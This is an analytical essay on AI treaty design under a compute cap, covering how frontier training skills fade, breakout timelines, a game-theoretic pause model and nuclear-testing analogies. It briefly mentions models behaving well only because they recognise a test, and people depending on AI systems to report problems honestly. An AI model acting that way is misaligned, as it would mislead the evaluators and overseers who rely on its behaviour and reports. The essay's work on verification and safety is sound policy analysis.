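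The disclosures would also cover how chips were used but not who used them. A company might report a small share of capabilities compute while its best pretraining engineers worked together on a few unusually instructive safety experiments. An inspector assessing skills would have to find out who ran the jobs, and the logs would help because each research job would have a named owner.

### A good home for idle experts, or a team in reserve?

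Training experts would be useful in safety research because they know how a model learns unwanted behavior during training and where a faulty experiment can mislead people. They also know what a large run needs, so they could help inspectors look for hidden runs. If governments meant to lift the ban once they could build advanced AI safely, this work might also shorten it.

Without safety jobs, many of the experts would post-train commercial models, which would preserve more of their frontier skills than evaluations or interpretability work would. Others might take jobs in countries outside the agreement. So even a government that wants frontier skills to fade has reason to pay these experts to test models or secure computer systems.

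The objection is that a safety department can keep a capabilities team together. If AI laboratories are like the ambulance companies that David and Brachet studied, keeping people in the same organisation prevents more skill loss than giving them the right practice. A company can also reverse an internal transfer overnight. Anthropic moved its staff indefinitely, with no minimum period, and they can still talk to former colleagues working on the next model.

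The objection is right about the first year or two, when nearly everyone could still do the old job and a laboratory could reassemble its team at once. After that, their readiness would depend much more on the work they had been doing since. Someone who had spent five years on evaluations would still have good judgement about models but would be badly out of practice at large training runs. A group that kept pretraining models to test data filters could still be called on for frontier training for as long as the experiments continued.

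Such pretraining experiments don't need many people. *Deep Ignorance* has ten authors, so it would be odd for a government to assign 200 engineers to similar work. Safety research is therefore a better place for most idle experts than the jobs they would otherwise take, as long as inspectors watch the pretraining experiments closely. But safety research would still keep the team's members easy to find, no matter how research projects were sorted.

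### The verdict on safety research

| Job | Evaluations and interpretability | Alignment training | Pretraining experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Slightly | Partly. The sets are small and carefully chosen | Largely, with less text |
| Choosing architecture and settings | Hardly | Mostly settings | Largely, within the whitelist |
| Predicting results from smaller runs | Hardly | Partly | Largely, if researchers train several sizes |
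| Splitting a model across chips | Partly, forwards only | Largely, if the team updates all the weights of a very large model | Slightly at 7 billion weights, largely near the cap |
| Keeping the arithmetic stable | Hardly | Partly | Partly |
| Recovering from hardware faults | Slightly | Slightly | Hardly, unless the run is near the cap |
| Reinforcement learning | Sandboxes and scoring only | Largely, if the method uses it | No |
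| Evaluation | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Deciding when to stop or roll back | No | Slightly | Partly |

On the four-question test, evaluations and interpretability involve the same task as frontier training in only one of the nine jobs, judging what a model can do. The models can be full-sized, but researchers mostly run them without changing their weights. Alignment training is similar to other post-training but usually smaller in scale. Pretraining experiments involve the same task as frontier training in most of the nine jobs, and their scale and coupling depend on the cap, as with any other small model.

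Mistakes in safety research can stay hidden for a long time. A filter may miss dangerous text, or a model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and neither fault causes a crash or a jump in the loss. Looking for such faults gives researchers good practice in doubting their results, but a failed safety experiment usually wastes far less compute than a failed frontier run.

Of the kinds of work permitted under a cap, safety research is the most likely to be done by people with frontier training skills, because laboratories can move their own experts into it, as Anthropic is doing now. How much those experts used their frontier skills would depend on their assignments. Most would stay skilled at evaluation but lose practice at running large training jobs. The few who pretrained models would keep about as much of their skill as other teams training small models.

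## Estimating how retained skill changes breakout time

A practised team shortens a breakout only by speeding up work that the rest of the project would otherwise have to wait for. The table below divides a breakout into stages and shows which can run at the same time. It assumes a training run the size of Grok 4's, which takes about two months on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The other durations are invented and describe a team in full practice.

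| Stage | Practised team | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining or converting chips | Varies | From the first day |
| Assembling the team and preparing, including small trial runs | 2.5 months | From the first day |
| Full-size trial runs | 0.5 months | Once the main cluster works |
| Main run | 2 months | After everything above |
| Post-training | 1 month | After the main run |

Small trial runs don't need the main cluster, so a state could do them on older machines while builders finished the new ones. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Arcee trained its two smaller models on 512 H200 chips and its largest on 2,048 new B300s. Full-size trials have to wait for the complete cluster, because many faults appear only there. Arcee expected its new machines to fail more often at first, so it set an alarm for whenever three minutes passed without a completed training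 step.

Engineers can write the tests and scoring programs for post-training early, but the post-training itself needs the finished base model. The total is therefore:

breakout time = the longer of (chips, preparation) + full-size trials + main run + post-training

Skill affects every part of a breakout except the chips. Suppose a rusty team needs 36% more time than a practised one for preparation, trials and post-training, and a very rusty team needs 2.5 times as long. Those are the effects of one and three idle years at Benkard's rate of forgetting for airliner production. The main training run depends mostly on the chips, so suppose that bad decisions and slow repairs stretch it from 2 months to 2.2 for the rusty team and 2.5 for the very rusty one.

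### When the chips are already serving models

Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, serving customers over fast links, and needs two weeks to convert them to training. Even a practised team needs longer than that to prepare, so converting the chips doesn't delay the start of training.

| | Practised | Rusty | Very rusty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 2.5 months | 3.4 | 6.25 |
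| Full-size trials | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.25 |
| Main run | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Post-training | 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Total | 6 months | 7.6 | 12.5 |

The very rusty team takes more than twice as long as the practised one. The times for rusty teams are probably overestimates, because the table doesn't account for the skill people regain as they work. A team that had spent six months preparing would surely be better at post-training than it was on the first day. AI agents could also do much of the preparation.

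Meta's experience provides a rough check on these totals. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta announced a new AI laboratory in June 2025 and released the lab's first model, Muse Spark, the following April. According to Fortune (2026), Meta says the team spent nine months rebuilding its methods from scratch, including the model's architecture and the selection of training data. Nine months falls between the rusty and very rusty totals. Meta's engineers were in practice, but they were a new group working on a new design, and a state that had kept its old code could skip some of that work. But Meta also calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", on which each generation of models tests the approach for the next. A state that wanted a much larger model might have to train several generations to get there.

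### When the state has to build a data centre

Now suppose the state has no suitable cluster. Finke cites build times of about four to 12 months, but these come from record builds and ambitious plans. The four-month figure matches xAI's first Colossus cluster, which had more than 100,000 H100s and took 122 days to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says xAI had been told to expect two years.

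Most projects take longer. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate of around 15 months for other companies' large training clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it tracked needed 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Getting electricity can take longer than constructing the building: *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for an ordinary American data centre's shell and an average wait of four years for power. A government in a hurry could put its own project at the front of the queue, so the slowest commercial times are a poor guide to how long a breakout would take.

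| Time until the cluster is ready | Practised | Rusty | Very rusty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (chips installed) | 6 months | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| 4 months | 7.5 | 8.2 | 12.5 |
| 12 months | 15.5 | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| 24 months | 27.5 | 28.2 | 30.3 |

With a 12-month build, the very rusty team finishes its preparation almost six months before the cluster is ready. Its lost skill then delays the state by 2.75 months, compared with 6.5 months when the chips are already installed. This assumes the team learns nothing while it waits. If it used the spare time to get fully back into practice, total breakout time would be 15.5 months, the same as for a team that had never stopped. Practice on a small cluster can't teach everything, so the real figure would be between 15.5 and 18.3 months.

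The very rusty team takes just as long with a four-month build as with installed chips, because its preparation takes longer than getting the hardware ready in either case. Taking away its cluster would therefore gain the other parties no time if the state could replace it that fast. Slowing the links between chips could have a similarly limited effect. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a roofed data centre, installing the racks and connecting the network take 150 days. If restoring fast links took that long, which is probably too pessimistic, a practised team would need 8.5 months instead of six, while the very rusty team would still need 12.5.

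Which kind of permitted work matters most also depends on the hardware. If small-model training had kept the very rusty team's preparation at full speed, the team would save 3.75 months with chips already installed, but no time if the hardware took 12 months to build. Regular post-training of commercial models would save 1.5 months in both cases, because post-training always comes after the main run. Practice on large clusters, such as under a carve-out for genome models, would also save the same amount in both cases, 1.25 months. Negotiators should therefore look hardest at who is still pretraining small models if the chips remain installed, and worry more about large runs and post-training if the chips have been removed.

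### How Gan's model of a pause works

These totals don't show how much time the other parties need. That is the subject of the model by Gan, in which the follower starts six months behind and advances partly by its own research and partly by picking up what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets close, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. If the follower's research ran at a constant speed *a*, it would catch a halted leader in this many months:

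T = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month. In Gan's full model, research speeds up over time.

Compute doubles every six months during the pause, but Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. A country that starts cheating a year into the pause can therefore do its own research at twice the original speed. In the main example, the leader's restart delay is zero, so the response window equals the follower's catch-up time.

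Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught within that window is low enough. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for a breakout that the rival doesn't answer, and 1.0 for an open race. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, which is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0). A shorter window requires more intensive, and therefore more expensive, monitoring to keep the chance that high. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because keeping the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race.

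| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The monitoring cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. If they also agreed to do the same amount of safety research and could verify it, the agreement would be worth 2.6 to each. They would have less reason to cheat and would accept a higher monitoring cost, so cooperation could last until month 25.5.

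Nearly all the inputs are assumptions. The six-month lag and the initial 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the growth of compute, the returns to research, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. Gan also set the leader's window, the time the follower would have to respond if the leader cheated, at 12 months. Nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from diffusion, and its value is set to make the model fit the lag and the catch-up time.

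The results are very sensitive to some of these choices. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation could never start, and at half the cost it could last until month 31.8. The date of 18.9 months is therefore only an illustration. The shrinking window is a more robust result, since it occurs whenever compute grows while the gap between the countries stays fixed.

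Gan's definition of a successful breakout is also debatable. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the halted leader after 12 months. But even if the leader waits out the full 36-month pause, it reaches the model's final milestone first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster than the follower's. The response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower can use it before the leader recovers.

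### When both sides are out of practice

Skill loss slows both the violator and the party that has to respond. Both effects can be added to Gan's model, where the violator's loss would slow the follower's own research and the responder's loss would lengthen the restart delay.

In the model, the follower's research capacity doubles every 12 months, so a team working at half speed has the capacity a practised team would have had a year earlier. Likewise, the rusty team from the worked cases is 5.3 months behind a practised one, and the very rusty team is 15.9 months behind. For the responder, the extra preparation time is 0.9 months for a rusty team and 3.75 months for a very rusty one. Gan finds that cooperation ends at month 14.8 instead of 18.9 if restart is delayed by one month, and at month 10.9 if it is delayed by two. Each month of delay therefore ends cooperation about four months sooner.

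The next table combines the two effects by adding the invented skill levels to Gan's model. Only the top left figure comes from Gan.

| Last month in which cooperation holds | Responder practised | Responder rusty | Responder very rusty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator practised | 18.9 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| Violator rusty | 24.2 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| Violator very rusty | 27 or later | 27 or later | 20.6 |

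In the two bottom cells on the left, cooperation holds until about month 27. After that, a violator this slow could not catch up before the 36-month pause ended, so the model no longer applies.

If both sides lose the same amount of skill, the date when cooperation ends hardly moves, from month 18.9 to month 20.5 or 20.6. This result depends on assuming that a practised team needs 2.5 months to prepare. If it needed five months, a rusty responder would lose 1.8 months, and cooperation between two rusty countries would end around month 17. So letting skills fade on both sides could make an agreement slightly safer or slightly less safe, and nobody knows the numbers well enough to say which.

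The table assumes that lost skill doesn't slow diffusion, but copying a rival's methods also takes skill. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so a rusty violator might be slower than the table assumes. The very rusty teams would have to forget faster than Lockheed did, which might happen if their laboratories broke up.

Skill may matter less than this for a more basic reason. Gan's pause begins when AI can already automate machine learning engineering. A government that had kept its models could then have them do most of the preparation, and the skills of its human engineers would affect both sides much less. The table fits a pause that starts earlier, while people still make the difficult decisions.

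The balance also changes if the response to a breakout doesn't involve training models. Gan's leader responds by restarting its own research. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the other parties would use diplomacy, sanctions and, if those failed, an attack on the cluster. These measures don't require people who can pretrain a model, although recognising a violation does take some expertise. Skill loss would therefore make such an agreement safer, because it would slow the violator and hardly affect the responders. A government's view of skill loss should depend on how it expects to respond to a breakout.

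### When one side has kept more skill

The date when cooperation ends shifts much more when one side loses more skill than the other than when both lose the same amount. In Gan's model, a practised violator facing a very rusty responder could end cooperation by month 4.7, while a practised responder facing a very rusty violator could sustain it until month 27. A compute cap could easily create such an imbalance by accident. For example, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would keep DeepSeek's engineers in practice but not those at the largest American companies. If China then broke the agreement, the United States would be the slow responder, so an agreement with seemingly equal terms would favour China more each year.

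The leader is already more exposed if the follower is strong. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind, with the same compute as the leader and no diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That is too short for cooperation to begin at the assumed monitoring cost. The leader could not tolerate a slow restart in so short a window.

A country outside the agreement may keep the most skill, since no cap applies to it. Finke considers an outsider that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. To let members stay ahead, Finke recommends allowing them to withdraw with four months' notice, which matches the fastest data centre construction so far.

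With the durations used above, a practised outsider would finish in 7.5 months if it built that quickly. A member that already had chips installed and gave notice on the first day could prepare during the four months and then start its full-size trials. A practised team at the member would also finish in 7.5 months, a rusty team in 8.2, and a very rusty one in 12.5, five months after the outsider. The member would probably have more chips and could shorten the main run, but not by five months. Finke's notice period is therefore long enough only if members keep their engineers in reasonable practice or can stop the outsider in some other way.

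Nobody would know these skill levels exactly. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to judge a team's readiness from its recent work. Each government might overestimate how much skill its rival had kept, and that fear could weaken an agreement even if both sides had lost the same amount.

### How much the chips matter

Scher and colleagues raise an objection to their own plan, which is that a country that kept its AI chips might break out so quickly that others would have little time to stop it. The worst skill loss in the worked cases added six and a half months to breakout time, far less than the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest it would take to rebuild a dismantled chip industry.

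Commercial lead times support this ranking, though with smaller numbers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a large data centre, and four to five years to build an advanced chip factory. The factory estimate depends on specialised suppliers still existing. A state that also had to replace them would need much longer, which would give its engineers years to retrain. The decade estimate also depends on training methods staying the same, since better methods could let a state manage with far fewer or older chips.

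Scher and colleagues nevertheless let the chips keep running, because they think inspectors can track them and don't consider a longer breakout time clearly worth losing every useful AI service. The chips are kept in declared facilities partly so that other countries can disable them if a government breaks the agreement. If that happened before the main run had finished, and rebuilding took 12 months, a state with a practised team would be 15.5 months from its goal instead of six. Its engineers' years of practice would have saved it less than three months compared with a very rusty team.

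## Choosing between preserving skills and letting them fade

Governments that agree to a cap could try to keep their engineers' frontier training skills alive through permitted work (stewardship), or they could design the agreement so that those skills fade (engineered decay). The United States has practised stewardship with nuclear weapons since it stopped explosive testing in 1992, and its experience is the best guide to what a state can preserve this way.

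### Nuclear weapons without tests

Stockpile stewardship is meant to keep existing warheads safe and reliable without setting one off. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that, in place of tests, the weapons laboratories got some of the world's most powerful supercomputers for simulating explosions. They could also keep doing underground plutonium experiments in Nevada that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory also has the National Ignition Facility, where 192 laser beams compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel until it fuses. Physicists can use the results to check parts of their simulations.

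The new equipment helped the laboratories recruit and train people who had never worked on a nuclear test. Even so, senior managers say that the reliability of the warheads ultimately rests on expert judgement. *Chapter 602*, the part of American law that covers the nuclear stockpile, requires a regularly updated plan for staff and for readiness to resume testing. The buildings also need attention. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports that many of the science facilities are decades old.

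### What weapon designers could not write down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented if designers stopped work and trained no successors. The physics would survive in textbooks, but a country that wanted to build the weapons again would have to recreate the designers' tacit knowledge.

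The study, which MacKenzie reprints in *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. They used programs of up to a million lines, yet they counted a prediction as good if the explosion came within 25% of it. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about 70. Both estimates are even lower than the 150 people David Luan would trust with a giant computing budget. One designer tried and failed to put the knowledge into a classified textbook.

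History partly supports the designers' view. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including secretaries, and less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first three tests failed or disappointed, partly because it had chosen not to copy the older laboratory's designs. The Soviet Union did try to copy the American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that it had a detailed description from a spy and still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. But much of that time was spent producing plutonium, so it doesn't measure the value of tacit knowledge alone.

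There is also evidence against a strong version of the argument. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, even though most of those countries had little contact with earlier designers. Some of the interviewees were also fighting a test ban at the time, so they had a reason to stress how much practice their work required.

MacKenzie accepts three further limits. People now know that a bomb is possible, which would encourage anyone trying to rebuild one. They could learn some of the skills elsewhere, for example in the nuclear power industry. And a state that wanted only a crude weapon might need much less expertise.

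### Maintaining warheads or designing them

People disagree about what stewardship preserves. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes a weapons scientist responding to activists who suspected that the new facilities were for designing new weapons. The scientist replied that the laboratories already knew how to do that, but didn't know how to certify warheads that had aged far beyond their planned life, when defects could spoil the symmetry a design depends on.

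Maintenance exercises some of a designer's judgement. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 requests a month per weapon system to judge whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. But assessing an old design is easier than producing a new one. In 2015 Congress created a separate programme, stockpile responsiveness, to exercise the whole range of skills from design to production, apparently because it doubted that maintenance was enough.

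The distinction has since become less important. In April, Williams (2026), who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), told Congress that the agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. The Department of Energy has requested 2027 funding for seven simultaneous warhead modernisation programmes and for better design and certification facilities. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) notes that the request has no budget line for nuclear testing.

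Modernising warheads shows that a government can turn a stewardship programme back towards production after more than 30 years, though it doesn't prove that the laboratories could design a completely new type without a test. A treaty partner should therefore assume that a programme that keeps experts in practice also keeps open the option of using them, whatever its official purpose.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

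A compute cap is more like the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons than the 1992 halt to American testing. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 agreement as a precedent for a numerical cap. Designers could keep testing smaller weapons under that limit, just as engineers under a compute cap could keep training smaller models. The 1992 halt ended American nuclear tests of any size, so AI engineers under a cap should keep their skills more easily than American weapon designers have since then.

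Only governments buy nuclear weapons, so a government has to pay for all the practice its weapons designers get. Under a compute cap, companies would still pay engineers to post-train and serve AI models, even without a government stewardship programme. A government that wanted those skills to fade would have to restrict a profitable industry.

AI offers less reason for a maintenance programme than nuclear weapons do. Warheads age, and somebody has to judge whether they still work, but a model's weights stay the same in storage. A government that kept a large pretraining team together would need another justification, such as science or safety research.

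The biggest difference is that AI systems can do some of the experts' work. The weapons codes of the 1980s could calculate an explosion, but experts had to judge which of the codes' approximations were reliable. Today's AI agents can help investigate why a training run has failed, so inspectors who interviewed only a state's experts could badly underestimate what the state was still able to do.

### What MIRI's research rules would do to skills

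Several measures in the MIRI draft could make frontier skills fade, but Scher and colleagues propose them to stop better methods from undermining the FLOP cap and to check that nobody is secretly developing such methods.

Article VIII divides restricted research into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which would have to stop. Countries would also have to prevent anyone from funding, publishing, supervising or teaching banned research. If the agreement lasted a long time, the rule on teaching might affect skills most, because veterans could not lawfully pass on banned methods. They could presumably still teach the approved recipes, so newcomers would learn an older version of the job.

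Article IX's interviews and employment checks would also cover people working in fields close to restricted research. A person's own government could observe the interview to prevent misconduct. These measures can show whether a team has stayed together, though they don't make anyone forget what they know. If 20 former pretraining leads joined the same weather institute within a year, inspectors would have good reason to visit.

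The draft's model for helping displaced researchers is the International Science and Technology Center, which was set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work and in touch with colleagues abroad, so they would be less likely to sell their knowledge. Paying the roughly 5,000 technical researchers at leading AI companies an invented salary of $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, less than a fifth of what the NNSA has requested for its weapons work. Paying only the core 150 would cost $150 million.

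The centre's achievement is hard to measure because nobody can count the scientists who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* considers how newer nuclear states could have found a workforce without recruiting unemployed Soviet experts. For AI, the effect on skills would depend on what work the money paid for. A former pretraining lead who moved into hospital software would gradually get out of practice, while one who trained genome models would not.

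### Reasons to preserve skills

A temporary agreement needs people who can restart training safely when it ends. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends such an agreement, called Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan, describes a temporary halt to all new training, after which companies would publish their algorithms. According to Gan, the plan has the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

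Engineers could keep training models in audited data centres until 2035, so their skills would be current when the pause began. If a team then did no relevant work for five years and forgot at Benkard's rate for aircraft production, it would have about 9% of its experience left. Over the same five years, a core group of 150 would shrink to 89 at the invented departure rate used earlier, 10% a year.

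If engineers let their skills fade, the AI systems of 2035 could do most of the engineering for them. People would then depend on those systems to train their own successors and to report problems honestly. The nuclear laboratories had a milder version of this problem during a voluntary three-year test moratorium that began in 1958. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their colleagues came to trust the computer programs too much, especially after some senior staff left. When testing resumed, an experiment showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

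For a restart like Plan A's, the skills most worth preserving are therefore evaluating models and recognising wrong explanations of failed runs. People can practise both on fairly small runs.

Deterrence is another reason to preserve skills. Under what is known as virtual deterrence, states without nuclear weapons might still deter one another if each could quickly rebuild them. A state that could quickly restart AI training might likewise discourage a rival from cheating. But Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a warning by Ford that former nuclear powers could find weapons design very hard to relearn after a long absence. A state's threat to restart training would be credible only if its team had stayed in practice, and a rival could easily mistake that practice for preparation to cheat.

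The argument for keeping inspectors' skills current is stronger. After the Gulf War, the American weapons designer David Dorn judged that Iraq's bomb designs were all primitive but each improved on the one before. Western experts also saw that the planned core was dangerously close to going critical, and that a fire or a minor shock might have set it off. Someone who had only read about bombs might have missed this. Inspectors of AI training would need to recognise when a supposed genome project was using code better suited to a language model. They would need their own practice, since code they last worked with ten years earlier would be a poor guide to what they were inspecting.

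### Reasons to let skills fade

The main argument for letting skills fade is that it gives other countries more warning. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and may make an unstable situation safer. They think that after a long enough gap, intelligence agencies might detect an attempt to rebuild nuclear weapons before it succeeded, especially if the state also had to make new plutonium or uranium.

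A state that had lost its AI skills would have to recruit people and run trials before a large training run. In the worked examples of breakout, this added at most six and a half months. The delay would help most if the chips were still installed, and it would help only if inspectors noticed the preparations.

Letting skills fade could also make governments less tempted to leave the agreement. A team that is ready to start can tell its leaders that a breakout would be quick, and its members could advance their careers through one. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling a whole system, including its institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons, as well as its materials and skills. By that standard, an AI laboratory that kept its staff, budget and ambition to build superintelligence would still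 put pressure on the agreement, even if its engineers were out of practice.

A fixed end date would add to the pressure. Finke points out that developers who expect an agreement to expire could use the remaining time to prepare for faster development. Those with an experienced team could start the day it lapsed.

However, the three limits on uninventing the bomb apply even more strongly to AI. Everyone would know that frontier training works, permitted AI jobs would teach many of the skills, and a state might settle for repeating an old training recipe. It could also have saved the code, the logs and its AI agents. Deliberately letting skills fade is therefore too weak to be an agreement's main protection, though it could usefully delay a state that had already lost its chips.

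The better choice depends mostly on how long the ban is meant to last. Few skills would fade in a pause of a year or two, so neither policy would achieve much. There is a good case for preserving skills during a five-year pause with a planned restart, preferably in a team that no single government controls. If the ban has no planned end, most frontier skills would have little use except to break it, and governments could let them fade while keeping enough experts for inspections.

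### Terms that limit practice

Six kinds of treaty term could put these choices into effect.

| Term | Effect on frontier skills | Main cost | How easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower cap | Removes practice at large scale | Better models that nobody may train | Harder as the cap falls, because smaller runs are easier to hide |
| A limit on carve-outs per organisation | Stops one team from doing large runs regularly | Slower scientific projects | Easy for runs, harder for people |
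| Bandwidth limits | Remove practice with large networks | Slower AI services and simulations | Fairly easy on site |
| A jointly run laboratory | Preserves skills in a shared team | Perhaps $300 million a year | Easy inside the laboratory, hard after staff go home |
| Published methods | Spread written knowledge but give little practice | Help for countries outside the agreement | Easy to see a release, hard to tell whether it is complete |
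| Equal allowances | Can keep the parties' skills closer together | The leader may lose more | Easy for FLOP, hard for practice |

A lower cap is the bluntest of these. It fails if a team chains runs that each stay just under the limit, as the draft's post-training rules might allow. Applications to start from the previous run's final weights would reveal this, and the treaty should apply the cap to the total FLOP of the series. A lower cap can also fail if methods improve until a permitted run produces a dangerous model, which evaluations of new models near the cap should reveal. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

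Limits on carve-outs would affect fewer people. The treaty might allow each organisation one exempt run every two years, which would be enough for most science but would leave a standing pretraining team idle for long periods. The team could get round this by moving between organisations. If ten institutes each had an allowance, the same engineers could work on five large runs a year. The warning sign would be the same names on successive applications from different organisations. To prevent this, the treaty should limit how often a person can work on an exempt run as well as how often an organisation can have one.

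Bandwidth limits take away practice with large clusters but leave people free to work on data, settings and evaluation, so they would do little to erode the judgement of the researchers who plan a run. Inspectors can check compliance by examining the cables and measuring the traffic. The limits would fail if a state could quickly reconnect its machines, and a stock of uninstalled fast switches near a data centre would suggest that it planned to do so. They would also fail if engineers found a good way to train over slow links. A small permitted run that suddenly needed far less communication than earlier runs of its size would be evidence of such a method.

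### Terms that share practice

A joint laboratory could do all runs above the cap, with staff from both sides working on the same machines. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, and 200 engineers at $1 million each would cost another $200 million a year. To avoid creating a more capable model, the laboratory could repeat an old training run with a known result, then delete the weights under supervision. Its staff would get practice with real failures, and inspectors could train there too.

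This arrangement fails if a government uses the laboratory to train its own breakout team. A country that held 100 posts would have 500 trained people after five years if it replaced everyone each year, but only 100 if each person served a five-year term. Rapid rotation would therefore be a warning sign, and a sudden recall of one country's staff would be a much more urgent one. The laboratory could also fail by advancing the frontier itself, and outside evaluators would have to detect this.

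Publishing methods would keep either side from gaining a large lead in secret. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a domestic version. For example, companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside users and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Auditors inside the companies would check these shares. Because the safety research would be published, the auditors wouldn't have to decide which work counts as safety research, and companies would have less reason to hide capabilities research in that share.

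In the nuclear case, the Soviet Union and Livermore both struggled even with detailed documents, which suggests that published methods would help rivals less than one might expect. But code is more complete than a description of a bomb, and an AI agent can help a newcomer use it. Countries outside the agreement would also benefit from published methods, and a covert project inside it could use them to get a better start. *Executive summary* notes that the risk of someone secretly developing superintelligence grows the longer a pause lasts.

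Publication fails if companies leave out the details that make a method work. Auditors could test for this by asking independent teams to reproduce the results of randomly chosen releases. If competent teams repeatedly failed, the cause might be deliberate secrecy or ordinary tacit knowledge, and the auditors would have to watch the original team at work to find out which.

Equal FLOP allowances, though seemingly fair and simple to write down, can leave two countries with very unequal practice. One might give its whole allowance to a single team while the other spreads it across 20 companies. A better measure is how many engineers on each side have worked on a run near the limit in the past two years. A large or growing difference would show that the equal-allowance term was failing. For a more direct test, each country could have a team attempt the same supervised run, and they could compare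 how long the teams took to prepare and how they dealt with failures. A team could pretend to be slow, though, so a good result would be more informative than a bad one.

Governments may also disagree about what is fair. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed Britain and the United States five tons of large warships each for every three of Japan's. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. Plan A would set national caps on the production of robots and computing hardware. The critique *Plan A by AI 2040* describes these caps as the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, with no natural point of agreement on the shares.

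Some of these terms conflict. Plan A would have companies publish their algorithms, while MIRI's Article VIII would forbid publishing banned research, so negotiators would have to decide whether they feared secret or shared progress more. Other terms work well together, such as a low national cap and a joint laboratory during a five-year pause. The cap would leave each country's own teams short of large-scale practice, while the laboratory would keep a few hundred people ready to restart training and inspect it. If one country recalled its staff, the others would at least know who had left and what those people had learned to do.
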